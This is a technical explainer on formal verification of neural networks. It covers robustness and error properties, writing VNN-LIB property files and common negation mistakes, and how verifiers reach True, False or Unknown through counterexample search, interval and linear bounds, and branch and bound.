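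They recommend avoiding both classification requirements where possible, because either one can contradict itself. If two reference inputs with different labels are less than 2ε apart, some input lies in both neighbourhoods and would need both labels. In most data sets, the examples are probably far enough apart to avoid this. Where some examples are ambiguous, no network could satisfy every property.

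### What the interval is centred on

Standard robustness centres the interval on N(x0), the network's own output. An engineer who knows the correct output t for the reference input can centre it there instead:

|N(x) − N(x0)| ≤ δ tests stability

|N(x) − t| ≤ δ tests error

Suppose the correct output of the small network at (1.0, 0.5) is 1.3. With δ = 0.2, the stability property is True, since every output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The error property permits outputs from 1.1 to 1.5, and the network violates it even at the reference input, where y = 1.0. In the extreme case, a network that returns 1.0 for every input always satisfies the stability property, even though its output is almost always wrong.

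Each kind of property still implies a bound on the other. If every output is within δ of the correct value, no two outputs are more than 2δ apart. If the output is stable to within δ and the error at x0 is e, the error anywhere in the input set is at most δ + e, which is 0.5 in this example.

For classifiers too, a property can be based on the data set's label or on the network's own prediction. If the network misclassifies x0, a property based on the label fails at once, but one based on the prediction can still be True. Casadio and colleagues argue for using the network's own output when training for robustness. Training already has a term that rewards accuracy, and a robustness term based on the label would mix accuracy with robustness by penalising a network that is stable but wrong.

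Total error often matters most to someone about to rely on the network. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, measure robustness this way, by estimating an upper bound on a network's mean squared error over a data set when noise perturbs the inputs. Their bound holds with high probability and applies to an average, so it does not rule out a large error on a particular input.

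Centring on t also assumes that the correct answer stays the same throughout the input set. This is reasonable if the noise is in the sensor, since a misread speed doesn't change the actual speed. If the true input values can change, the correct output may change too, in which case a fixed interval is unsuitable.

### Three benchmarks with different centres

In the competition's cGAN benchmark, one network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The inputs are the requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. Ladner and colleagues describe the requirement as an interval for the estimated distance, slightly wider than the range of requested distances but with the same centre, which is the value the output should have. Because the estimate also comes from a network, a True verdict shows that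 the two networks agree to within the interval, but not that the picture is right.

A fixed interval is also a loose way to compare two quantities that both vary. Suppose the requested distance runs from 9.5 to 10.5 metres and the permitted estimate from 9.3 to 10.7. A picture requested at 10.5 metres and estimated at 9.3 would pass despite a mismatch of 1.2 metres.

LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, deals with this by letting the interval move with the input. Its designers had approximated the controller with a set of linear models, each for one region of inputs, and wanted to know whether the approximation was good enough. The requirement for each region is

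A·x + b + U_lb ≤ N(x) ≤ A·x + b + U_ub

where A·x + b is the linear model and U_lb and U_ub are the lower and upper limits on its error. Because the competition's property format could not express output bounds that depend on the input, the designers passed the input values through to the output and added a layer for the linear model. On the square, the small network agrees exactly with the linear model 2·x2, so both error limits could be zero. A fixed interval would have to allow ±0.2.

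NN4Sys collects networks used in computer systems. Two of its eleven networks are learned indexes, which predict where a database has stored a record. The system then searches near the predicted position, so the prediction error determines how far it has to look. The specification pairs each input interval with an output interval, and every input in the first must give an output in the second. The remaining networks estimate how many records a query will return or choose the quality of a video stream. They have similar error bounds, and some properties also require a larger input to give a larger output. That requirement compares two runs of the network, so a fixed output interval can't express it.

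### How wide the interval should be

As the learned index shows, a good δ comes from how the output is used. Suppose the small network returns a steering angle in degrees, and the vehicle stays in its lane as long as the angle is within 0.6 degrees of the correct one. If the network's error on clean inputs is at most 0.25 degrees and the steering motor adds up to 0.1 degrees, that leaves 0.25 degrees for sensor noise. With δ = 0.25 the property is True, because noise moves the output by at most 0.2 degrees.

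With δ = 0.05 the property is False, as before, but nobody in the vehicle would notice an angle of 1.1 degrees instead of 1.0. Retraining the network to remove the violation could reduce its accuracy for no benefit. With δ = 1.0 the property is True again, but it permits any angle from 0 to 2, so it would also be True of a network that sometimes failed to turn at all. Setting the tolerance too wide is the more dangerous mistake, because nobody has a reason to recheck it after a True verdict.

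Sometimes domain knowledge is enough to set the whole interval without a reference output. The Collins Aerospace benchmark on component wear includes "if-then" properties, which require the predicted remaining life to fall in an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall in given ranges. In the electrical grid benchmark, the network's outputs measure how badly a proposed solution breaks limits on voltage, generation and power flow. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers adjusted the threshold and the noise by testing whether a standard attack could easily find a counterexample, although an engineer could take the acceptable violation from the grid's operating rules. Their method is a sensible way to make a benchmark neither too easy nor impossible, but the resulting threshold doesn't indicate what a grid can tolerate.

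Logits have no physical unit, so it is hard to say what a change of 10 means. One way to set δ is the 2δ rule, which keeps δ below half the top logit's lead at x0. If only the class matters, it is simpler to compare the logits directly.

### Two networks that return quantities

Most work on robustness concerns classifiers, and two attempts to verify regression networks, which return quantities, ran into difficulties. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, built a network for a small robot car that follows a track of Lego road plates. The network takes a greyscale image of 112 × 112 pixels and returns two coordinates for the centre of the track. They aimed to prove standard robustness, measuring changes in both input and output by the largest change in any single value. They trained one network in the ordinary way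 and another with the robustness requirement built into training.

The tool NNV computed the following bounds on the two coordinates for one image.

| ε | Training | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Ordinary | 9 to 107 | 19 to 97 |
| 0.001 | With the requirement | 8 to 107 | 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | Either | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

A horizontal range from 9 to 107 is 98 pixels wide, so wherever the reference output lies, one end is at least 49 pixels away. These bounds cannot prove the property for any δ below 49, which is close to half the width of the image. At the larger margin, ε = 0.01, they cover the entire image. That margin is only about two and a half brightness levels if the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1.

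Bukhari and colleagues take the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to changes in its input. The bounds could equally be wide because the method is coarse, since NNV's bounds enclose every possible output but need not be close to the real extremes. Other tools did not show which explanation is right. ERAN returned Unknown, Reluplex and BaB could not process the network, nnenum stopped with an error, and α,β-CROWN would have needed modification for regression.

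Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, got further with a much smaller network. It controls a simulated drone, a few centimetres across, modelled on the gliding seed of the Javan cucumber. The network has six inputs describing the drone's motion and position, eleven hidden units, and one output, which sets how far to shift the drone's centre of mass. They trained two versions, one in the ordinary way and one with adversarial training that penalised steep changes near the data points.

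Kessler and colleagues wanted to verify Lipschitz robustness, but the verifier Marabou could not handle a tolerance that depends on the input distance. They instead verified standard robustness with a fixed tolerance δ = L*/ε, where L* is a parameter. This formula is odd because the tolerance shrinks as the noise margin grows. A Lipschitz constant of L* would imply a tolerance of L*·ε, which at ε = 0.001 is a million times smaller. The results are easier to read in terms of δ. Each figure is the share of training points for which the property held.

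| ε | δ | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 96.1% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 17.0% | 23.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | timed out | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | timed out | 13.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | timed out | 92.5% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

With ε fixed at 0.01, the adversarially trained network's success rate rises from 0% to 100% as the tolerance δ grows from 0.001 to 1, so a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing δ. If the output is on a scale from 0 to 1, as the inputs are, a tolerance of 1 allows any output.

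The pair of success rates for the ordinary network at δ = 0.1 looks wrong. The rate rises from 96.1 to 98.5 per cent when ε becomes ten times larger, but a bigger box with the same tolerance can only make the property harder to satisfy. Some runs may have covered only part of the data before time ran out, or the tolerance in the code may have differed from the formula.

Kessler and colleagues also wrote requirements based on what the output does. An output of at least 0.187 makes the drone pitch down, so they required such an output whenever the drone is more than y* above its target path. The smallest y* for which Marabou could prove the property was 46 for the ordinary network and 30 for the adversarially trained one. The drone's horizontal position only runs from about 0.5 to 42 in the same model, and they call a region this wide useless in practice. The weakness of the proven guarantee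 is easy to see because the output bound has a clear meaning.

### Taking the network's confidence into account

For classifiers, a requirement can also depend on the network's confidence. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In the first, a network recognises a picture of a horse with 85.64 per cent confidence, but after a small perturbation it answers "deer" with only 24.13 per cent. In the second, the answer remains "ship", but confidence falls from 96.17 to 22.21 per cent. Only the first violates classification robustness, although an engineer might well prefer to accept it and reject the second.

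Their framework defines confidence as 100 times the softmax probability and provides a small grammar for output requirements. A basic condition either compares the confidence in one class with a fixed number, or requires a weighted sum of the logits plus a constant to be positive (or at least zero). "And" and "or" combine conditions to any depth. The grammar covers several kinds of robustness:

- Relaxed robustness accepts a change of class if the network's confidence in the new class is below a threshold τ.
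- Strong robustness applies when the confidence at x0 is at least τ1, and requires the class to stay the same with confidence above τ2.
- Smoothness requires the confidence in the original class to change by less than τ.
- Top-k robustness requires the same k classes to have the k highest scores, in any order.

Afzal and colleagues describe smoothness as a simplified form of Lipschitz robustness. Since its tolerance does not depend on the input distance, smoothness is closer to standard robustness applied to a single confidence value.

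Most verifiers work with linear conditions, and softmax contains exponentials. The framework therefore replaces each confidence condition with one on the lead of a class over its nearest rival. If that lead is below

g = −ln(100/τ − 1)

then the confidence is below τ. For τ = 80, g is about 1.39. The replacement is safe for proofs but can produce false alarms, because the confidence also depends on the remaining classes. With ten classes, a lead of 1.39 can go with a confidence as low as 31 per cent. A True verdict for relaxed robustness at 80 per cent is therefore reliable, but a reported counterexample might have a confidence of only 31 per cent, and someone should check it by running the network.

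To spare verifiers the nested conditions, the framework turns them into extra layers at the end of the network. The requirement that the small network's output lie between 0.8 and 1.2, for instance, becomes a new output

z = ReLU(y − 1.2) + ReLU(0.8 − y)

which is zero exactly when both conditions hold. At y = 1.25 it is 0.05. An "or" needs the opposite convention, in which a large value means true, so the framework subtracts the signal from a constant wherever "and" and "or" alternate. The verifier then only has to compare one output with one number. The number of added units grows in proportion to the length of the requirement, whereas rewriting it as a plain list of alternatives can make it exponentially longer.

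Afzal and colleagues tested this on 8,870 combinations of network and property, with networks ranging in size from 512 activation units to the 138 million parameters of VGGNet-16. On handwritten digits, Marabou did better with the added layers than with the same requirements written directly as constraints, and α,β-CROWN with the added layers did better still.

A weaker requirement was sometimes harder to verify. The relaxed version of top-k robustness, with k up to 2, accepts an input if either the top class or the top pair stays the same, so it holds wherever the usual property does. On the digit and CIFAR-10 images, the share of problems with a counterexample fell from 15.7 to 9.4 per cent, but timeouts rose from 12.7 to 32.2 per cent and proofs fell from 71.7 to 58.5 per cent. Afzal and colleagues suspect that the more complicated combination of conditions is the cause.

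Confidence thresholds also mean different things for different networks. The traffic-sign networks gave every reference image a confidence of 100 per cent. Relaxed robustness made no difference to their results, as 42 of the 45 problems had counterexamples at every threshold up to 98 per cent. One network classified an 80 km/h sign as a 120 km/h sign with 99.99 per cent confidence. On the digit images, no reference confidence reached 57 per cent, and some correct predictions had about 23 per cent. A threshold of 80 per cent probably excludes most of the errors those networks can make. Strong robustness with τ1 at 57.5 per cent was True for every digit image only because the condition on x0 was never met, so Afzal and colleagues had to lower τ1 to 22 per cent before the property tested anything.

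## Writing the property so that the verifier checks what was meant

Most verifiers take the trained network as a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for moving models between programs. They take the property as a second file in VNN-LIB, the standard format for properties. A property file can have valid syntax and still make the verifier check the wrong property, often because the file has to describe the opposite of what the engineer wants.

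### The file describes a counterexample

A property requires that every input in the set X give an output in the set Y. The verifier searches for a single input that breaks it, so the file lists the conditions such an input would meet:

x is in X, and N(x) is not in Y

This is why "unsat" means True and "sat" means False.

The input bounds therefore go into the file as they are, and the output requirement goes in negated. For the small network with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, the permitted outputs run from 0.75 to 1.25, and the file reads:

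```
(assert (>= X0 0.9))
(assert (<= X0 1.1))
(assert (>= X1 0.4))
(assert (<= X1 0.6))
(assert (or (<= Y0 0.75) (>= Y0 1.25)))
```

The comparison sign comes before the two values it compares, so the first line means X0 ≥ 0.9. Numbering starts at zero, so X0 and X1 are the inputs x1 and x2. A counterexample has to satisfy all five lines. Outputs on this square run from 0.8 to 1.2, so no counterexample exists and the answer is "unsat". With δ = 0.05, the limits in the last line become 0.95 and 1.05. The input (1.0, 0.55), whose output is 1.1, then satisfies all five lines, and the answer is "sat".

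Real files are much longer because every input needs its own bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for a network with 792 inputs that takes a couple of thousand lines, although its definition fits on one line. Hardly anyone will read such a file in full, so a mistake in the script that generated it can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Negating a condition on classes

Suppose a digit classifier should keep predicting 3. The property joins nine comparisons by "and", so it fails as soon as one rival draws level. The file therefore joins the reversed comparisons by "or":

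```
(assert (or (>= Y0 Y3) (>= Y1 Y3) (>= Y2 Y3)
            (>= Y4 Y3) (>= Y5 Y3) (>= Y6 Y3)
            (>= Y7 Y3) (>= Y8 Y3) (>= Y9 Y3)))
```

The rule behind the swap is one of De Morgan's laws: "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)".

A property that forbids a class needs "and" in the file. An example is the ACAS Xu property that rules out "clear of conflict" for an approaching intruder straight ahead. These networks choose the advisory with the lowest score, a convention that MathWorks calls unusual in its documentation. A counterexample is an input at which "clear of conflict", output 0, scores no higher than any of the other four:

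```
(assert (and (<= Y0 Y1) (<= Y0 Y2) (<= Y0 Y3) (<= Y0 Y4)))
```

Someone who assumes that the network recommends the advisory with the highest score would write ≥ throughout. The verifier would then search for inputs at which "clear of conflict" is the least recommended advisory. A well-behaved network has many such inputs, so it would fail the check.

### Mistakes that make a verdict meaningless

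Reversed polarity means writing the desired behaviour into the file instead of its negation. For the small network, the last line would then require Y0 to lie between 0.75 and 1.25. The reference input satisfies this, so the answer is "sat" and a good network appears to fail. Someone will probably notice, because the supposed counterexample's output is within the desired bounds. The error is worse with a network that returns 5 everywhere on the square. No input satisfies the reversed file, so the answer is "unsat", and the engineer takes it as proof that the network behaves as desired.

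This mistake is easy to make when following the paper that introduced VNN-LIB. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate the format with a cruise controller, listing the input ranges together with −3 ≤ y0 ≤ 1, the accelerations the controller should produce. A competition verifier given these lines would search for a safe acceleration and report it as a violation. The explanation below the formula gives the range as −1 to 3, so anyone copying the example must also work out which range is right. You can check the polarity by running the network on the reference input and substituting the input and output into the file. If the reference input meets the requirement, at least one assertion must be false.

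Writing "and" instead of "or" in the small network's last line requires an output that is both at most 0.75 and at least 1.25. No such number exists, so every network passes. Splitting the line into two assertions has the same effect, because all assertions must hold together. In the digit example, "and" describes an input for which 3 ranks last of the ten classes, so a network that classifies every 3 as an 8 could pass. Running the verifier on a property known to be false can catch this mistake. For the small network, setting δ = 0.05 makes the property false. For a classifier, the false property can require the class that ranks second at x0. The reference input is then a counterexample, so an answer of "unsat" shows that the property is written incorrectly.

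An empty input set also makes every network pass. The set is empty if even one input has a lower bound above its upper bound, which can result from clipping in the wrong units or from applying relative noise to a negative reading. A few lines of code can confirm that each reference value lies between its bounds. Another check is to replace the output requirement with one that any output meets, such as Y0 ≥ −1,000,000, and run the file again. The verifier must then return "sat".

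Strict and non-strict inequalities differ only at the boundary, but this can change a verdict. The exact negation of y ≤ 1.25 is y > 1.25. The file above uses ≥ instead, so an output of exactly 1.25 counts as a violation, and "unsat" proves slightly more than the property requires. This makes no difference at δ = 0.25. At δ = 0.2 the property is true, but the input (1.0, 0.6) gives exactly 1.2, so the verifier returns "sat" for the non-strict file. The non-strict form is still the more portable choice. According to Ladner and colleagues, Agate, an entrant in the 2026 competition, could not read strict inequalities when its developer submitted it.

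If a classifier's right class has to win outright, the exact negation uses ≥. With > instead, a network that gives every class the same score never produces a counterexample, so it counts as robust at any margin. Substituting equal scores into the output assertion shows how a file treats ties. The assertion should come out true if the right class has to win outright.

Strict input bounds carry a different risk, which is that they can leave the input set empty. DNNV's *Examples*, part of the documentation of a Python tool for writing properties, states local robustness with x − ε < x′ < x + ε. Excluding the endpoints hardly matters when every input has some noise. But if even one input has zero noise, its two bounds are equal and no number lies strictly between them, so the property taken literally allows no inputs at all. The Collins Aerospace properties hold most of their inputs fixed, so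 they need ≤.

Normalisation often happens in the program around the network. Exporting the network to ONNX then leaves it out, so the bounds must be in normalised units. In DNNV's version of the ACAS Xu property, the distance to the intruder runs from 1,500 to 1,800 feet. Subtracting the average of 19,791 and dividing by 60,261 turns this into −0.3035 to −0.2986. If someone enters 1,500 directly, that corresponds to a distance of about 90 million feet, or 17,000 miles.

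According to the documentation for CAISAR, a verification platform with its own specification language, its ACAS Xu bounds differ from the written specification for this reason. The ACAS Xu networks also circulate in two versions, and bounds written for one are wrong for the other. MathWorks uses a version that takes measurements in physical units, and rescales both weights and inputs when it needs to match the competition's version. A user can check that the units match by running the exported ONNX file on the reference input, in the units of the property file, and comparing the result with the output of the deployed system. For the small network, the input (1.0, 0.5) must give 1.0.

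### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left undefined

VNN-LIB 1.0 borrowed its notation from SMT-LIB, an older standard for programs that solve logical formulas. It had no formal grammar, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifiers came to accept mutually incompatible variants.

Pixel numbering can easily be misunderstood. Demarchi and colleagues allow a file to identify a pixel by row and column or by a single running number. They describe the running number as row-major, meaning that it counts along each row in turn, but their formula counts down each column. In a 28 × 28 image, the pixel in row 0, column 2 is number 2 in row-major order but number 56 by the formula. If a script follows the formula and the verifier reads the numbers in row-major order, the verifier will check an image with the digit's rows and columns swapped.

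Version 1.0 also lacked a formal semantics, a definition of the exact mathematical problem each file stands for, so nobody could prove that a verifier or a translation program was correct. Part of the difficulty is that ONNX has no formal semantics either. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation explains convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, in one sentence.

A property file could not state which kind of numbers the verifier should assume, although a proof for exact real numbers can fail for the rounded arithmetic of the deployed program. A file could also refer to only one network, with one input list and one output list. To compare two networks, people merged them into a single ONNX file, so they verified something they would never deploy.

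Accounts of the old format, version 1.0, still conflict. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its formal foundations in May 2026. A file now starts with a version number and declares each network, with the shape and number type of its inputs and outputs. After the version line, the property of the small network reads:

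```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.9) (<= X[0] 1.1)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.4) (<= X[1] 0.6)))
(assert (or (<= Y[0] 0.75) (>= Y[0] 1.25)))
```

The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the result may not hold for the deployed program. The type "float32" specifies 32-bit floating-point arithmetic instead. A type-checker can also reject mistakes such as the index X[2] when X has only two elements, numbered from 0, or the constant 0.5 where the input is a whole number.

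The grammar also allows several networks in one query, or several runs of the same one. This makes it possible to state that a larger input must give a larger output. For the small network, the following query asks whether raising x2 while x1 stays the same can ever lower the output:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
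  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= X[1] C[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] D[0]))
```

The words "equal-to f" mean that both declarations refer to the same model, so the verifier can reuse results from one run in the other. The verifier returns "unsat" because a higher x2 never lowers h1 or raises h2. A related keyword, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

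The formal semantics defines a query as the question of whether some choice of inputs to the given networks makes every assertion true. Since ONNX has no semantics of its own and keeps changing, Roy and colleagues define VNN-LIB relative to what they call a network theory, a list of what a model format must supply, including its number types and a way to read each model as a mathematical function. A new release of ONNX then needs a new network theory but no change to VNN-LIB. They wrote the whole standard in Agda, a programming language that checks definitions and proofs. This guards against inconsistencies within the standard and gives developers a basis for proving their tools correct. It does not define what an ONNX operator computes, which has to come from the network theory.

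VNN-LIB's Python package parses and type-checks a file before a long verification run. It will not catch the mistakes described above, because a file with reversed polarity or an empty box is still a well-formed query. The writer also has to negate the requirement by hand, since the grammar has "and", "or" and comparisons but no "not" or "for all".

Adoption was quick. At VNN-COMP 2026, all 24 benchmarks in the main track were available in versions 1.0 and 2.0, and four of the six in the extended track were available only in version 2.0, including one on whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifiers could process most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they couldn't interpret. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

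### Letting a program do the negation

DNNV and Vehicle let the engineer state the desired behaviour and leave the negation to software. In DNNV, the ACAS Xu property for an intruder straight ahead takes one statement:

```
Forall(x, Implies(x_min_normalized <= x <= x_max_normalized,
                  argmin(N(x)) != 0))
```

This is close to the English sentence, and "argmin" makes it plain that the lowest score wins.

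Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, describe how Vehicle translates such a statement. It replaces "for all" with "there is no counterexample", then moves the "not" inwards until it reaches the comparisons. For the small network the steps are:

for all x in the square: y ≥ 0.75 and y ≤ 1.25

there is no x in the square with: not (y ≥ 0.75 and y ≤ 1.25)

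there is no x in the square with: y < 0.75 or y > 1.25

The program replaces "and" with "or" and makes each non-strict inequality strict, which prevents the false alarm at δ = 0.2. Some verifiers don't accept "or", so one property may become several queries, as Vehicle's *Verifying a specification* explains. Here, one query is for y < 0.75 and another is for y > 1.25. The property is True only if both are "unsat". Vehicle combines the answers and reports a verdict on the property as the engineer wrote it.

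Vehicle can also translate between physical quantities and network inputs. VNN-LIB has variables only for network inputs and outputs, so Vehicle has to express every other variable in terms of those. For the two sensors that drift together, x1 = 1.0 + t and x2 = 0.5 + t, so t = x1 − 1.0. The limit on t then becomes 0.9 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.1, and the second equation becomes x2 = x1 − 0.5. This works if Vehicle's solver can invert the equations, which is straightforward for linear ones such as normalisation. Daggitt and colleagues write that properties in DNNV and CAISAR cannot in general include normalisation. DNNV's ACAS Xu example therefore normalises the bounds in separate lines of Python, which the engineer has to get right.

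A property written this way can still be the wrong one. DNNV's example of local robustness has a default noise margin of 1.0 and no clipping. If pixels run from 0 to 1 and someone forgets to set the margin, no useful classifier will pass. The translated queries are also worth checking, and Vehicle prints them if the user runs its compile command without naming an output folder. Vehicle can also store a hash, or fingerprint, of each network file with the verdict, so that someone can tell months later whether the network in use is still the one the verifier checked.

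## How a verifier reaches True, False or Unknown

Most verifiers start by searching the input set for a counterexample, because this step takes the least computation and finding one settles the property at once. If the search fails, they calculate bounds that the output cannot cross for any input in the set. If those bounds lie inside the permitted range, the verdict is True. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and repeats the process on each until it proves every part (True), finds a counterexample (False) or runs out of time (Unknown).

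The small network goes through all of this with ε = 0.1 and three tolerances: 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15.

### Searching for a counterexample

Random sampling is the simplest search, but most verifiers use the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the requirement. If a value leaves the box, PGD moves it back to the nearest bound before taking another step.

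With δ = 0.15, the permitted outputs range from 0.85 to 1.15. At the reference input (1.0, 0.5), the gradient is (0, 2), so changing x1 has no effect and raising x2 by 0.05 raises y by 0.1. Two such steps lead to (1.0, 0.6), where y = 1.2. This is above 1.15, so the verifier returns False after running the network only a few times.

The search is less reliable on larger networks. The gradient describes only the linear piece around the current input, so the search can stop at a local peak even when a higher one exists elsewhere in the box. Verifiers therefore restart from many random points, but they can still miss counterexamples. The competition benchmark SoundnessBench contains counterexamples designed to be hard to find with PGD. According to Ladner and colleagues, SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, found none of them in 2026, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and the runner-up, vibecheck, found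 39.

With δ = 0.25 or 0.5, every search for a counterexample fails because none exists. A failed search can't rule one out, so the verifier then attempts a proof.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest proof method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one layer at a time. If the inputs of a layer have midpoints c and may move by r in either direction, the layer's sums have midpoints Wc + B and may move by |W|r, where |W| is the table of weights without their minus signs. A ReLU then turns any negative bound into zero. For the small network:

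h1: from 0.9 + 0.4 to 1.1 + 0.6, or [1.3, 1.7]

h2: from 0.9 − 0.6 to 1.1 − 0.4, or [0.3, 0.7]

y: from 1.3 − 0.7 to 1.7 − 0.3, or [0.6, 1.4]

A tolerance of 0.5 permits outputs from 0.5 to 1.5. The interval for y fits inside that range, so the property is True. A tolerance of 0.25 permits only outputs from 0.75 to 1.25. The interval doesn't fit inside that range, so a verifier with no other method would return Unknown.

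The exact range is 0.8 to 1.2, so the interval is twice as wide as necessary. An output of 0.6 would require h1 = 1.3 and h2 = 0.7 at the same time, but h1 is 1.3 only at (0.9, 0.4) and h2 is 0.7 only at (1.1, 0.4). Interval arithmetic tracks each unit's range separately and ignores that both depend on x1.

In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) give a similar example with two expressions, 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where each variable lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds their sum by −5 and 9. Adding the expressions first gives 2 + z, which lies between 1 and 3.

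Intervals are attractive because they require little computation. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), computing all the bounds in a network takes about as much computation as running the network four times.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds avoid much of this waste by tracking formulas instead of plain numbers, but they take more computation. In the square around (1.0, 0.5), x1 cancels and the output is y = 2·x2, as before, so the bounds are exactly 0.8 and 1.2. This proves the property with δ = 0.25.

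| δ | Permitted outputs | Intervals | Linear bounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | prove it | prove it | True |
| 0.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 | undecided | prove it | True |
| 0.15 | 0.85 to 1.15 | undecided | undecided | False, from (1.0, 0.6) |

The linear bounds in the last row are exact, but they don't justify a False verdict by themselves. Bounds can be too wide, so a verifier normally returns False only when it has found an input that violates the property.

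Cancellation is this neat only while every ReLU stays on one side of zero. A ReLU whose sum can be either negative or positive is called unstable, and no single linear formula describes it. The verifier encloses it between two lines instead. If the sum z runs from l (negative) to u (positive), then

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Widening the margin to ε = 0.3 makes h2 unstable, because x1 − x2 now runs from −0.1 to 1.1. The lower line gives y ≤ (1 − α)·x1 + (1 + α)·x2. This upper bound on y is 2.1 with α = 0 and 1.6 with α = 1, which in this example is the exact maximum. The upper line gives y ≥ 0.35, while the exact minimum is 0.4. The CROWN method chooses α by a fixed rule. Its refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts α to tighten the bounds, which takes longer but can turn Unknown into True.

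### Why the bounds loosen

In the small network, as long as ε is below 0.25, the exact range is 1 ± 2ε and the interval is 1 ± 4ε. The excess of 2ε on each side grows with the margin while the tolerance stays fixed, so a large enough margin pushes the interval outside the tolerance. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measures looseness as the change that the intervals allow divided by the change that the gradient predicts. As ε approaches zero, this ratio approaches a constant that is at least 1, and in this network the constant is 2. A smaller margin helps because the excess becomes small compared with δ, even though the interval is still twice as wide as the exact range.

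Above ε = 0.25, h2 becomes unstable and linear bounds pick up errors too. In a large network, each increase in the margin can make more ReLUs unstable. The competition benchmark ReluSplitter isolates this effect by rewriting networks to have more unstable ReLUs while computing the same function. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem, settled 52 of the benchmark's 120 problems, while α,β-CROWN settled all 120.

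Depth loosens the bounds further because interval arithmetic draws a new box around the results after every layer. For example, if a square with sides of 0.2 is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides of about 0.28. Rotating that box back and drawing another upright box around it gives sides of 0.4, even though the original square is back where it started. Mathematicians call this growth the wrapping effect.

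Krukowski and colleagues prove that the overestimate compounds across layers. If each layer only rotates n values at random, it multiplies the width of the computed box by about √(2n/π), while the exact width grows by that factor only once, regardless of depth. With 100 values per layer the factor is about 8, so after five layers the bounds are roughly 4,000 times too wide. Wider layers also loosen the bounds. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) calculates that for two linear layers with random weights and 500 units between them, the exact range is only about 6 per cent as wide as the computed one.

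These results are for networks with random weights and no ReLUs, so they don't predict the error for a particular trained network. Training can also select weights for which intervals work well. But Krukowski and colleagues report that plain intervals fail on ordinarily trained networks. To fix this, they too track linear formulas, with one extra variable for the error at each unstable ReLU.

### Splitting the problem

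Suppose the margin is 0.3 and the tolerance is 0.62, so that outputs from 0.38 to 1.62 are permitted. The exact output range, 0.4 to 1.6, fits within these limits, but the linear bounds are 0.35 and 1.6, and 0.35 is too low. If the search also finds no counterexample, the verifier divides the problem, which is the "branch" step in "branch and bound".

The verifier can divide the input set. Halving the range of x2 at 0.5 gives two boxes. In the lower box, x1 − x2 is always positive, so y = 2·x2 and the output runs from 0.4 to 1.0. In the upper box, the linear bounds on the output are about 0.93 and 1.6. Both ranges fit within the property's output bounds, so the property is True. Halving the range of x1 instead would have left one box with a lower bound of about 0.37, and that box would need further splitting. A good rule for choosing what to split therefore saves a lot of time.

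It can also divide the cases of an unstable ReLU. If x1 ≥ x2, then y = 2·x2, which lies between 0.4 and 1.6. If x1 < x2, the unit h2 outputs zero and y = x1 + x2. Over the whole box this sum reaches 2.1, so the verifier has to use the condition x1 < x2. Since x2 − x1 is positive, adding it can only increase the sum:

x1 + x2 ≤ x1 + x2 + (x2 − x1) = 2·x2 ≤ 1.6

The β in α,β-CROWN is the multiple of such a condition that the tool adds. The tool chooses β to make the bound as tight as it can.

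Splitting the input range can also make up for crude bounds. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, where intervals returned Unknown, splitting the range of x1 into eight slices gives an interval of 0.775 to 1.225 on every slice, which is narrow enough to prove the property. Splitting x2 would not help, because the excess width comes entirely from x1.

In the general procedure that Ren and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps a queue of open subproblems and computes the smallest amount by which the bounded outputs of each one satisfy the requirement. A positive amount proves the subproblem, while a negative amount means the verifier must split it again, unless it has found a real counterexample there. If the queue empties, the verdict is True. When the verifier splits only ReLUs, the process must end, because fixing every ReLU leaves a linear problem that can be solved exactly.

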